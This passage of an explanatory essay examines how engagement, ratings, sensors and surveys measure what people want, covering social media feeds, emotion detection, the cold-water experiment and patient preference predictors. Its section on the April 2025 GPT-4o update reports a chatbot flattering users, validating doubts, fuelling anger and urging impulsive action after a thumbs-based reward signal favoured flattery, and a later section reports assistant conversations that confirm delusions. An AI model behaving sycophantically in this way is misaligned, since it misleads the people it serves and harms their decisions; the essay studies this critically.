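|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.95 | 0 | 20 | 40 |
| Moreish | 0.90 | 0.91 | 20 | 10 |
| Very moreish | 0.90 | 0.95 | 29 | 1 |
| Too moreish | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0 | 0 |

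The second and third feeds both double the length of Ruth's visits, but one doubles their value to her and the other halves it. A platform that records only the length can't tell the two apart. If it keeps making the feed more moreish because engagement keeps rising, her visits will lengthen until they are worth almost nothing to her, and then she will suddenly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the feed with the highest engagement is worth exactly zero to the user.

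Moreishness isn't always bad, because the posts that make it hardest to stop reading may also be the funniest. Suppose the value of a post to Ruth rises from 3 to 4 as p rises from 0 to 1. The best feed for her then has a p of about 0.68, at which she reads 12 posts per visit and gains about 25. Engagement is highest at a p of about 0.97, at which she reads 40 posts and gains nothing.

Engagement can also be misleading for someone with no impulsive self. If Ruth wants to learn to fix a tap, a platform could show her ten clear videos worth 3 each or fifty rambling ones worth 1.2 each. The rambling series keeps her five times as long, but after subtracting 1 per video for her time, its net value is 10 instead of 20. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the most engaging feed is worse for her than the best one, it is either more moreish or, like the rambling series, has a longer span and a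 lower value. If nothing on the platform is very moreish and everything is worth about the same, maximising engagement comes close to giving her the best feed.

A platform could look for several signs of which situation it is in:

- It could ask people how satisfied they are after visits of different lengths. In the model, once visits are long enough, satisfaction rises with length if q is larger than p and falls if p is larger. A very long visit must include a long stretch of interest or a long stretch of compulsion, and it probably includes more of whichever lasts longer.
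- It could count visitors as well as minutes. If visits are getting longer but fewer people are coming, the feed is probably becoming more moreish.
- It could insert a suggested break. Someone who is still interested will carry on, while someone who was only hooked has a chance to leave.
- It could turn on autoplay, which starts the next video automatically, and see what people watch more of. If celebrity gossip gains much more than science, gossip is probably more moreish.

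It could also ask people how much of their time on the platform they regret. But Kleinberg and colleagues warn against simply minimising regret, since somebody who never visits has nothing to regret. They also acknowledge that the data alone aren't enough to interpret the effects of design changes, which also requires some prior idea of how the changes affect people. And they make a normative assumption, as with the simulated diners, by counting the reflective self's preferences as the user's actual preferences.

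### Limits that people set for themselves

If Ruth had only a reflective self, she would not need a screen-time limit, because she could stop when she had had enough. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) report in *Digital Addiction* that letting people set limits on their future screen time substantially reduced their use in a randomised experiment. Temporary incentives to use social media less had an effect that outlasted the incentives, which suggests that using social media is partly a habit. From a model fitted to the results, they estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. Their 2026 policy brief, *Digital addiction*, puts the share at about a third and advises policymakers to consider ways of helping people follow their own long-run preferences.

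The estimate depends on the assumption that people judge their own interests best when they set the limit. That is more plausible here than in many other cases, because people chose their own limits and nobody had to guess what they would regret. But even if a third of Ruth's use is unwanted, she may still be better off with the app than without it. Suppose she reads ten posts that she wants and then five that she doesn't. Using the numbers above, the visit is worth 20 − 5 = 15. She would gain 5 from a limit that stopped her after ten posts, but lose 15 by deleting the app.

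However, Allcott and colleagues also found signs that people are only partly aware of their self-control problems. In the two-selves model, Ruth never opens an app that will leave her worse off, because she correctly predicts how long she will stay. If she expects to read two unwanted posts but reads thirty, she may keep visiting a feed that leaves her worse off. That might help explain why, in experiments cited by Kleinberg and colleagues, people who stayed off social media appeared no less happy, and some appeared happier.

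### An audit of Twitter

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared what Twitter's algorithm selected with what users said they wanted. In February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown them and the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. The recent tweets reflect whom each user chose to follow, so the comparison shows what the algorithm adds to those choices. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and said, for each one, how the author seemed to feel, how the tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

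The table shows some of the differences between the algorithm's selection and the recent tweets. The differences are in standard deviations, a measure of how much the answers usually vary. Researchers often call a difference of 0.2 small and one of 0.5 medium.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility to a political out-group | +0.24 |
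| Reader's anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader's opinion of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such political tweets | −0.18 |

Participants in the audit slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall, but for political tweets they preferred the ones it had not selected. Engagement may still be quite a good guide to what people want on other subjects, such as football. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the engagement-ranked feed, so a company that looked only at time spent would have concluded that its users were happy with that feed.

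Milli and colleagues then used the participants' answers to simulate a different feed, made up of the ten tweets each person most wanted to see out of the roughly twenty they had rated. This feed contained less anger and hostility than the algorithm's, but almost all of the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the algorithm's feed, and there were fewer tweets by people on the other side.

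On Facebook, by contrast, asking people about their preferences removed the bias. A white user who scrolls past a black friend's posts may be sorry to learn that she does it, whereas many people who avoid the other party's tweets apparently mean to. When Milli and colleagues broke ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of less hostile ones, hostility fell a great deal and readers did not see more from their own side. The small pool of tweets may also have affected the original result. The algorithm had chosen about half of them for engagement, so participants may have had few civil tweets from the other side to pick.

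### Feeds that follow stated preferences

More recent studies have tried other ways of using what people say they want. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults arranged their own news feeds. They said they preferred high-quality sources, but their engagement showed no such preference. The feeds they arranged had less in common with an engagement-maximising feed than randomly ordered feeds did. They contained about as much politically opposing material as the engagement-maximising feed, though the Twitter audit might suggest they would contain less. But the participants had also said they wanted a diversity of political views, so even a feed that people arrange themselves may not match what they say they want.

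*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) ranks feeds by broader values. Its 141 participants completed a values questionnaire, then compared pairs of feeds made from posts that Twitter's algorithm had selected for them. One feed ranked the posts by engagement and the other by one of the participant's top four values. Participants said which feed contained more content reflecting that value. This tests whether people can recognise the values in a ranking, which is a necessary step, but not whether they want that ranking, since someone who values tradition may not want to read about it in their feed.

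Large companies also survey their users. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes random surveys, shown between short videos, in which viewers rate how well the last one matched their interests. When Meta checked its earlier methods of identifying people's interests against the answers, only 48.3% of the interests they had identified were correct. It now trains a model on the survey answers to help rank videos, and PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model* (2026) reports that this matched videos to interests better and kept more people using the platform. But the survey question is about interests, not whether watching was a good use of time, so someone who can't stop watching videos about cake could truthfully give them all top marks.

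The largest of the recent field experiments, reported in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), did not use stated preferences. It changed the feeds of 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X (formerly Twitter) for six months around the 2024 American election, comparing the platforms' usual rankings with five alternatives meant to benefit society. For example, one promoted posts that showed compassion, curiosity or reasoning, while another added news from reliable sources. On average, the new rankings reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties by about 0.03 standard deviations. People spent slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit and slightly more on X. They also reported slightly worse experiences, and their well-being did not change measurably. A feed can therefore benefit a country slightly while being slightly less pleasant to read. Ruth might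 accept that trade-off, since she values things other than her own welfare, but her clicks can't show whether she does.

### When stated preferences deserve priority

Stated preferences can be aspirational. Ruth may say she wants long articles about foreign affairs because she would like to be someone who reads them. If she gets them and never opens one, her impulsive self may be stopping her, or she may not enjoy foreign affairs. Her statement and her clicks are the same in both cases. One way to find out is to give her the feed she asked for, let her switch it off at any time, and ask her again after a month. If she has switched it off and doesn't miss it, her first answer was probably a poor guide. If she reads less than before but wants to keep the feed, her first answer was probably a good guide.

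They can also be uninformed. Someone who has only seen insults from the other party can't say much about whether she would enjoy a civil argument with it, just as the orphan in the monastery couldn't say whether he would like to be a cook. If an algorithm treated her first answer as final, she would never find out.

For these reasons, a person's judgment of something she has just experienced usually deserves more weight than a general wish. Ruth knows whether the last half hour was worth it better than she knows what she will want to read next year. But her judgment deserves this extra weight only if she can assess the experience straight away. She can usually tell at once whether a joke was funny, but she may need weeks to discover that advice was bad, and people increasingly ask chatbots for advice.

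### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning too focused on pleasing people. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

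OpenAI trains its chatbots partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

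OpenAI has not published the weights of its signals, but an invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose Ruth writes that she is about to send her manager a furious message. An honest answer that advises her to sleep on it scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on user approval. A flattering answer that praises her courage scores 6 and 9. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and user approval has the rest, the honest answer scores higher overall, 7.4 to 6.6. If the main signal has 60%, the flattering answer scores higher, 7.2 to 6.8. The model now learns to flatter, even though the signals are no worse than before and user approval still has less than half the weight.

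OpenAI's tests before the release missed the problem. None of the tests it required measured sycophancy, and its general tests of the model's behaviour looked good. It also ran an A/B test comparing the new version with the old one, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. But this test relied on thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so it had much the same weakness as the training. If people reward flattery, a more flattering model will do well in such a test. The only warning came from some of OpenAI's expert testers, who felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

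By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It has since promised to test for sycophancy before releases, to let problems with personality or honesty block a release even when the A/B tests look good, and to give more weight to the judgement of people who try out the model. It also planned an optional early testing phase for users.

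It is still uncertain how much the thumbs data contributed. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment, and neither of its two accounts reports a test that removed only the thumbs signal. In the first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blames too much attention to short-term feedback and promises to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction instead. That would be an improvement if people eventually recognise bad advice.

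### How people rate conversations that may harm them

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for evidence on this in conversations with Claude, an assistant made by Anthropic, where Sharma and McCain both worked. They call someone disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are false, her value judgements are not really her own, or her actions don't fit her values. A conversation seldom reveals a person's values, so they mostly measured disempowerment potential. This is high if, for example, Claude confirms a delusion, tells the user whether she is a good person, or writes all her messages to a boyfriend.

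They analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, using automated tools that kept the conversations private. A version of Claude rated the potential for each kind of disempowerment as none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a lenient test on a four-level scale. According to Anthropic, there was severe potential for distorted beliefs in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, for distorted value judgements in 1 in 2,100 and for distorted actions in 1 in 6,000. At that rate, an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for distorted beliefs. Moderate or severe potential of some kind was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%.

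Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of disempowerment got a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Some conversations contained signs that the harm had actually happened. For instance, some users had sent a message that Claude wrote for them, then came back to say that it "wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their intuition. Ratings were well below average where there were signs of distorted actions or value judgements, but still above average where users seemed to have adopted false beliefs and, in some cases, acted on them.

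The researchers compared different conversations, with each rating applying to a whole conversation, and did not follow the same users over time. The ratings therefore do not show that people approved at first and regretted it later. The low ratings are also partly a result of the method, because the researchers used expressions of regret as one sign of a distorted action, and people who express regret are unlikely to press thumbs-up. The high ratings from people with false beliefs are more informative. Someone who now thinks that her neighbours are spying on her will probably be as grateful to the chatbot next month as she is today, so measuring her satisfaction later would not reveal the harm, and somebody would have to check whether the neighbours are spying.

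Instead of training a chatbot directly on raw ratings, many companies first train a preference model, which learns from human judgements to score answers and then guides the chatbot's training. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, had Claude answer each one up to 32 times, and used the preference model to select the best answer. Increasing the number of answers to choose from made little difference to how often the selected one was disempowering. So the preference model did not favour such answers, as users appeared to, but it did not reliably score them lower either.

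It is also unclear how often a thumbs-up for such a conversation is a mistake. Users mostly asked for what they got, and Sharma and colleagues allow that the ratings may reflect a lasting human wish to defer to others. They don't consider deference harmful in itself. Suppose Ruth comes home from a night shift, asks Claude for a message to her sister cancelling Christmas, and sends it unchanged. She may have wanted to cancel for weeks and been too tired to find the words. Or she may wake up that afternoon and wish she had phoned her sister instead. The conversation and the thumbs-up would look the same in both cases.

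## Pulse, face and brain signals

The conversation and the thumbs-up don't show whether Ruth really wanted to cancel Christmas, but a wristband might have recorded her pulse as she sent the message. The historian Yuval Noah Harari has popularised the idea that such data could let algorithms know people better than they know themselves. *When Artificial Intelligence Knows Too Much (or Too Little) About You* (Lev-Ram, 2019) reports that he advised a Stanford University audience to get to know themselves better "because now, you've got competition". According to Screenshot's *Humans could soon be ‘hacked’ by AI, expert warns*, he expects surveillance to go "under our skin" next, and thinks that within ten to thirty years algorithms could tell people where to work and whom to marry. In Nautilus' *Yuval Noah Harari Is Worried About Our Souls*, he argues that sensors could monitor emotions because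 emotions are biochemical. He says in ServiceSpace's *When Tech Knows You Better Than You Know Yourself* that the algorithms don't need to be perfect, only to do better than the average human being.

Suppose Ruth's wristband records a jump in her pulse whenever the ward manager calls. To advise her based on this, her assistant has to infer what she is feeling (dread, perhaps), then what she would prefer (to stay at home), and what would be good for her. Any of these inferences can fail. Her pulse may jump because she runs upstairs to get the phone. She may dread every shift beforehand and still want to go. Or she may want to stay at home on a night when company would do her good.

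### From signals to emotions

Several companies have sold software that is supposed to read emotions from faces, which many people assume they can do themselves. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviews the evidence for anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. It cites an analysis of 76 studies with 4,487 participants, which found that during episodes of these emotions, people made the expected face, such as a scowl for anger, 22% of the time on average. The figure ranged from 11% to 35% depending on the emotion. Software that used scowls to detect anger would therefore miss most anger, and it would also raise false alarms, because people scowl when they are concentrating.

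In the same analysis, the correlation between how strongly people made the expected face and how strongly they felt the emotion averaged 0.31, which accounts for only about a tenth of the variation. Psychologists disagree about whether such links are weak. Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021) found an average effect of only 0.13 for full expressions. A reply, *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), argues that their data show a substantial association, up to 1.5 times the size of the average effect in social psychology. Both sides can be right, because a link can be strong enough to support a theory of emotion but too weak for reading one person's face.

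Averaging over many people makes predictions of emotion much more accurate. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* describes reactions to 2,185 videos. The researchers could predict the average experience of each video very accurately from viewers' faces, but individuals varied widely. A film studio could use such a system to find out which scenes frighten audiences, but the system would be much less reliable at telling whether Ruth was frightened.

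Signals from inside the body have similar problems. Barrett and colleagues report that when people become angry, they may sweat more, less or the same amount, and that they also sweat more during other emotions. Individual studies have found patterns in the body or brain that distinguish emotions, but other studies find different patterns, even with the same methods and similar participants. The studies may disagree simply because their measurements were too crude.

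Recent results from electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp, look much better. Some programs identify emotions with over 90% accuracy in people who were not in their training data. But Xu and Plataniotis (2026), in *How Much of Cross-Subject EEG Emotion Recognition Is Stimulus Memorization?*, point out that in some popular datasets each video has a fixed emotional label, and the people used for testing watch the same videos as the people used for training. A program that can tell from the EEG which video is playing will give the right label without detecting any emotion.

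Xu and Plataniotis retested three published programs on new people watching new videos. Accuracy fell by 2 to 44 percentage points, depending on the program and the dataset. One program told positive clips from negative ones with 82% accuracy on familiar videos and 61% on new ones. Because the test procedure inflated the scores, the same program still scored 60% on new videos after training on shuffled labels, which gave it nothing to learn. Another program fell only from 76% to 74%, so some methods may be detecting something more general.

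Watching videos in a laboratory is also much simpler than ordinary life. *EmoPhone* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) collected phone and Fitbit data from 282 students at a Korean university in three annual studies. For about four weeks, the students reported their feelings roughly seven times a day. Programs then predicted from the sensor data whether each report was high or low. The scores below are the probability that a program ranks a random high report above a random low one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect program scores 1.

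| Whose feelings the program predicted | Average of four measures | Stress |
|---|---|---|
| The same students, on later days | 0.598 | 0.627 |
| New students in the same year's study | 0.568 | 0.554 |
| Students in another year's study | 0.542 | 0.525 |

Better programs may extract more from the raw signals. But the programs were scored against students' own reports of their feelings, so even a perfect score would show only that a program could predict those reports. It could not show that the program identified the students' feelings more accurately than they did.

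In the Nautilus interview, Harari compares monitoring emotions with detecting early cancer. A doctor can check a cancer alarm with a biopsy, even if the patient feels well, but nobody has a comparable test for anger. Barrett and colleagues describe the search for bodily signs of an emotion as circular, because researchers must first decide when people are having the emotion, and they usually rely on what participants say or on their own judgement.

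### Wanting and liking

In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, Robinson and Berridge (2024) argue that the brain handles wanting and liking separately. Liking is the pleasure of having something. "Wanting", which they put in quotation marks, is a pull towards a reward and anything associated with it. It depends on the chemical dopamine and need not be conscious. If they are right, sensors that reliably detected a surge of motivation when Ruth sees something would not show that she will enjoy it.

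In the 1980s, most neuroscientists thought dopamine produced pleasure. Rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, much as human babies do, so researchers expected rats without dopamine to stop licking their lips. The researchers destroyed 98–99% of the dopamine in the relevant brain areas. The rats never ate or drank voluntarily again, but they still licked their lips when someone put a sweet solution in their mouths. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue food more without increasing their signs of enjoyment.

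An animal can even want something painful. In another experiment, researchers stimulated each rat's amygdala, a part of the brain, whenever the rat encountered a rod that gave mild electric shocks. Rats normally avoid such a rod after one or two shocks, but these rats kept returning to touch it and climbed over a barrier to reach it. The stimulation did not make the shocks any less unpleasant.

Telling from a rat's face whether it likes a taste is much easier than telling from a person's face which of six emotions they feel, so it is consistent to trust the first and doubt the second. The evidence from humans also does not depend on faces. People with Parkinson's disease, who have lost much of their dopamine, rate the taste of chocolate and milkshakes as highly as other people do, even when they are too apathetic to seek them out. Up to 45% of those who take drugs that directly stimulate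 dopamine receptors may develop strong new urges, which sometimes lead to compulsive gambling or shopping. Some patients crave far more of their medication than their doctors have prescribed, without necessarily liking it more than other patients do.

Some researchers dispute how much of addiction the theory explains. Some of them think that addicts take drugs mainly to escape withdrawal, and others say that addiction is a choice like any other. Even if wanting and liking differ only sometimes, this is a problem for a personal model, because its designers need to know which one a signal measures.

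One experiment supports part of Harari's claim. Cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine or another for salt water. They said both buttons gave a placebo and that they were pressing both equally often, but they pressed the cocaine button more. Someone who counted the presses therefore knew something about the users that they did not know themselves.

Robinson and Berridge cite a finding that heroin users whose attention was more strongly drawn to heroin-related things were more likely to relapse within three months. An eye tracker might therefore predict a relapse that a recovering user sincerely says will not happen. The same prediction, however accurate, could lead his assistant to call his sponsor or, if it treated his gaze as a preference, to find him a dealer.

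Harari's warning about manipulation is therefore more plausible than his claim about self-knowledge. A company that wants to keep people coming back only has to find out what triggers wanting. Rats become more attracted to a signal that predicts food half the time than to one that always predicts it. A company could discover a similar effect in its customers without learning anything about what they enjoy.

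### Brain activity and market forecasts

Brain scans can sometimes predict the public's purchases better than the opinions of the people scanned. Genevsky, Yoon and Knutson (2017), in *When Brain Beats Behavior*, scanned 30 people while they decided whether to contribute to 36 documentary films on Kickstarter, a website where the public funds new projects. Afterwards, they rated how much they liked each project, how likely it was to succeed and how it made them feel. Half of the projects later reached their funding targets. The table shows how accurately different kinds of data predicted the participants' choices and the projects' success. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

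| Data | Participants' own choices | Success on Kickstarter |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings (and, for Kickstarter, choices) | 86.4% | 52.9% |
| Activity in selected brain regions | 57.8% | 59.1% |
| Activity across the whole brain | 58.7% | 67% |

Participants' ratings predicted their own choices far better than brain scans did, and adding the scans to the ratings did not improve the prediction. The comparison somewhat favours the ratings, because participants gave them after choosing and may have made them match. The scans predicted success on Kickstarter better than the ratings did, and a second study had similar results. *Brain Activity Foreshadows Stock Price Dynamics* (Stallen, Borg and Knutson, 2021) likewise found that activity in one brain region forecast changes in the direction of stock prices when participants' choices and conventional indicators did not.

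*Neuroforecasting reveals generalizable components of choice* (Genevsky, Tong and Knutson, 2025) explains this by dividing the value of an option to a person into a part that most people share and a part that is peculiar to her. Early emotional responses in the nucleus accumbens, a region that is also central to "wanting", mostly reflect the shared part. Her final choice also reflects the personal part, which adds noise to a forecast of other people's choices. On this account, the forecasts don't imply that a brain scan shows what a person wants better than she knows it herself. In two experiments, scans forecast the choices of internet users about as well whether or not those users resembled the people scanned, while forecasts from the scanned people's choices got worse as the resemblance decreased.

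Suppose a film about dogs has a shared appeal of 5 and a film about nurses has 3. Ruth's personal part is −4 for the dog film, because a dog bit her as a child, and +2 for the nurse film, so she values them at 1 and 5. A scan that measured only the shared part would correctly predict that the public will prefer the dog film, but wrongly predict that Ruth will too. A proxy model needs the personal part, which the forecasters want to remove.

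A good sales forecast also doesn't show that the buyers will be better off. A film meets its sales target when enough people pay for it, whether or not they enjoy it, and a company could use the same forecasting method to choose the most tempting cigarette packet design.

### The cold-water experiment

Even someone who chooses from experience may choose what felt worse. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993), 32 male students put a hand in cold water twice. In the short trial, they kept one hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds. In the long trial, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it there for another 30 seconds while the water gradually warmed to 15 °C. This was still unpleasant, though less so for most of them. The order of the trials and the hand used in each varied, but neither affected the results.

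The students then had to repeat one of the trials, and 22 of the 32 (69%) chose the long one. Nobody who wanted to minimise pain would do this, because the long trial contains all the pain of the short one plus more.

During the trials, the students turned a dial to show their discomfort on a scale from 0 to 14. The average reading was about 8.4 after 60 seconds in both trials, and it fell by 2.65 during the extra half-minute. To simplify, suppose a student's discomfort is 8 for the first minute and then falls steadily to 5. The table compares the two trials.

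| Measure | Short trial | Long trial | Which looks better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discomfort added up second by second | 480 | 675 | Short |
| Average of the worst and final moments | 8 | 6.5 | Long |
| Students who chose to repeat it | 10 | 22 | Long |

The second row is a rough model of memory. In several studies, people judged past experiences mainly by the worst moment and the end, and largely ignored how long they lasted. For example, patients had colonoscopies that lasted from 4 to 69 minutes, but the duration had no significant effect on how bad they later thought the examination was. The students in the cold-water experiment nearly always chose the trial they remembered as less uncomfortable. On average they judged correctly which trial was longer, but this hardly affected their decisions, and one of them muttered that his choice "doesn't seem to make much sense".

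Here choice followed memory, but it does not always. Kahneman and colleagues doubt that the same students would have kept a hand in the slowly warming water if someone had offered them a dry towel after 60 seconds. A choice made during an experience depends more on how it feels at that moment, and other choices depend on wanting or duty. Ruth may accept a shift on a ward where she remembers being miserable, because she thinks she ought to. So a record of her feelings, her memory of them and her choices can each favour a different option.

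Her manager could use this. If he added an easy extra hour to each night shift, with breakfast for the whole team, Ruth would be more tired in total, but she might remember the nights more fondly and accept more of them. Her memories and choices would then be evidence for the change, despite the readings from her wristband.

Kahneman and colleagues ask whether a doctor may prolong a painful procedure with a period of milder pain if the only benefit is that the patient remembers it as less painful. Few patients would agree to this if the doctor described it in advance, but most who had experienced both versions would probably choose the longer one. We usually give more weight to a choice based on experience, but this choice rests on a faulty evaluation of that experience. Kahneman and colleagues say there may be no straightforward answer about which preference should count.

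### Would better measurement settle the matter?

A hedonist can answer the doctor's question. If welfare is the balance of pleasure and pain, the added pain makes the patient worse off unless the better memory leads to better feelings later. The memory might make him less afraid of his next examination, or persuade him to attend one that saves him from a painful illness. On this view, memories and choices are imperfect evidence about feelings, and a complete and accurate record of how Ruth feels would settle what is good for her.

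The cold-water experiment supports part of this reply, that a record made at the time can correct a person's memory. Most of the students said afterwards that the long trial had caused less discomfort overall, and Kahneman and colleagues could show that they were wrong. But the record came from a dial that the students turned themselves, so their memories were corrected by their own earlier reports, not by a sensor that measured their feelings more accurately than they could.

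A hedonist might hope that sensors will eventually replace the dial. People must have first judged thermometers by their own sense of hot and cold, but they now trust a thermometer even when a feverish child feels cold. Researchers could similarly calibrate a sensor against calm, immediate reports, then rely on it when people are confused or embarrassed. This is a reasonable plan for physical pain, where reports are fairly consistent. It is harder for emotions. Different thermometers give similar readings, but Barrett and colleagues found that the bodily signs of an emotion vary from study to study. If a sensor indicated that Ruth was unhappy and she calmly disagreed, we would not yet know whether to trust the sensor or Ruth.

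Even if that problem is solved, someone must still add up the readings. The students' two trials are unusually easy to compare because one contains the other, which isn't true of Ruth's evenings. A night shift might give her one hour of distress at level 8 and leave her otherwise content, while an evening at home might give her three hours of loneliness at level 3. Simple addition gives 8 for the shift and 9 for home, so the shift looks slightly better. But if an hour at level 8 is really five times as bad as an hour at level 3, the shift is much worse. Settling this requires a scale on which equal differences stand for equal amounts of feeling, and a sensor that only ranks her moments from worst to best doesn't provide one.

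Even with such a scale, the total would settle the matter only for someone who already accepts hedonism. Suppose Ruth spends the last two hours of a shift sitting with a dying patient who has no family. Her sensors correctly record that these were the worst hours of her week, and thinking about them makes her sad for years. She is still glad she stayed, and considers it one of the best things she has done. A hedonist can praise her for staying and still say that it was bad for her. Others, who may agree with the hedonist about every sensor reading, will say that her life went better because she stayed.

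## Patients who can no longer decide

Ruth can correct a sensor that misreads her mood, but many hospital patients can't correct mistakes about what they want. Suppose that, years after retiring, Ruth has a severe stroke and can no longer speak or follow an explanation. Her doctors need to know whether to attempt cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if her heart stops. CPR means pressing hard on the chest to keep blood moving, and it might give her several more years or a few bad weeks on a ventilator. The right decision depends on how Ruth would weigh a longer life against a more dependent one, so the doctors ask her sister what Ruth would want.

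### Deciding for someone else

Ruth might have left an advance directive, a document setting out how she wanted doctors to treat her if she lost the ability to decide. But *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* points out that most people never write one, and that a directive often doesn't cover the situation the patient ends up in. Ruth might have written "no machines" while thinking of years in a coma, not of a week on a ventilator with a treatable infection.

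Without a directive, a surrogate has to decide for Ruth. Under substituted judgement, the surrogate chooses what Ruth would have chosen. Under the best-interests standard, the surrogate chooses what is best for her overall. Ruth's sister has always been bad at guessing what Ruth will do but good at knowing what would suit her, so she would do better under the best-interests standard. In many parts of the world, however, surrogates have to start with substituted judgement.

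*Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides substituted judgement into two parts. The first is the counterfactual question of what Ruth would have decided in these circumstances if she still had the capacity to decide. The second is the moral claim that her doctors should do what she would have decided. Better predictions help only with the counterfactual question.

### The accuracy of relatives

Researchers test surrogates by describing imaginary illnesses to people who can still decide, asking them which treatments they would want, and asking their relatives to guess the answers. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) combined 16 studies, with 151 scenarios and 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The surrogates were right 68% of the time. They did no better if the patient had chosen them, or if the two had already discussed the patient's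 wishes.

*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* describes surrogates as no more reliable than chance. That is too harsh if chance means tossing a coin, since the average relative predicts a patient's choice correctly 68% of the time. But if 68 out of 100 patients would refuse a certain treatment, a stranger who guessed "no" every time would be right just as often.

Patients also change their minds. A systematic review by Auriemma and colleagues, cited in the same article, found that most people's end-of-life wishes stayed the same over time and as their health changed, but about 30% of patients changed theirs unpredictably. So Ruth's sister may remember exactly what Ruth said five years ago and still be wrong about what Ruth wanted last month. Some of the surrogates' errors in the 16 studies may have been accurate reports of what the patient used to want.

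### Patient preference predictors

In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a computer tool to help surrogates, which they called a patient preference predictor. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes how researchers would survey many people about their age, education, religion, health, general attitudes and experiences, and ask which treatments they would want in various situations. The researchers would then use the answers to build a statistical model that predicts people's wishes from their characteristics. When Ruth came into hospital, her doctors would enter her characteristics and get back a probability, such as a 72% chance that she would refuse CPR.

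Brian Earp and colleagues proposed a personalised version, the P4, in 2024. It would be a language model trained on Ruth's emails, blog posts, medical records, questionnaires and recorded conversations with her doctors. Developers would start with an ordinary language model, which predicts the next word or part of a word in a text, and fine-tune it by continuing its training on Ruth's data until its predictions reflected her opinions as well as her style. They could train it several times on the most relevant passages, such as a talk with her doctor about resuscitation.

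The doctors would then describe Ruth's condition and ask the P4 what she would want. The P4 could also give reasons for its answer. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a man who wrote in a 1990 email that he would never want to be kept alive in the state of a friend's father, who could not communicate after a stroke. Ruth's sister and the doctors would weigh such evidence with everything else they knew, and they would still make the decision.

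Earp and colleagues want the P4 to identify the treatment that fits a patient's deeper values, rather than simply imitate the patient. This standard is close to what Ludwig and colleagues call considered judgement. Suppose Ruth was so afraid of needles that she would have refused a drip even to save her life. An accurate imitation of her would reproduce that refusal, even if the drip fitted her deeper values. Aiming for deeper values is sensible, but it makes the P4 harder to test, because a prediction that differs from what Ruth would have said may be either an error or a correction.

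### Tests on people who can still answer

Georg Starke and Ralf Jox, two critics of the P4, warned against "preference parrots" and later helped build the first working predictor based on machine learning. In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, Starke, Schopp and colleagues (2025) used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want CPR. One version of their predictor used only demographic facts, another used data of the kind found in health records, and a third added more information about the person's preferences. All three predicted the answers better than the people's own partners did.

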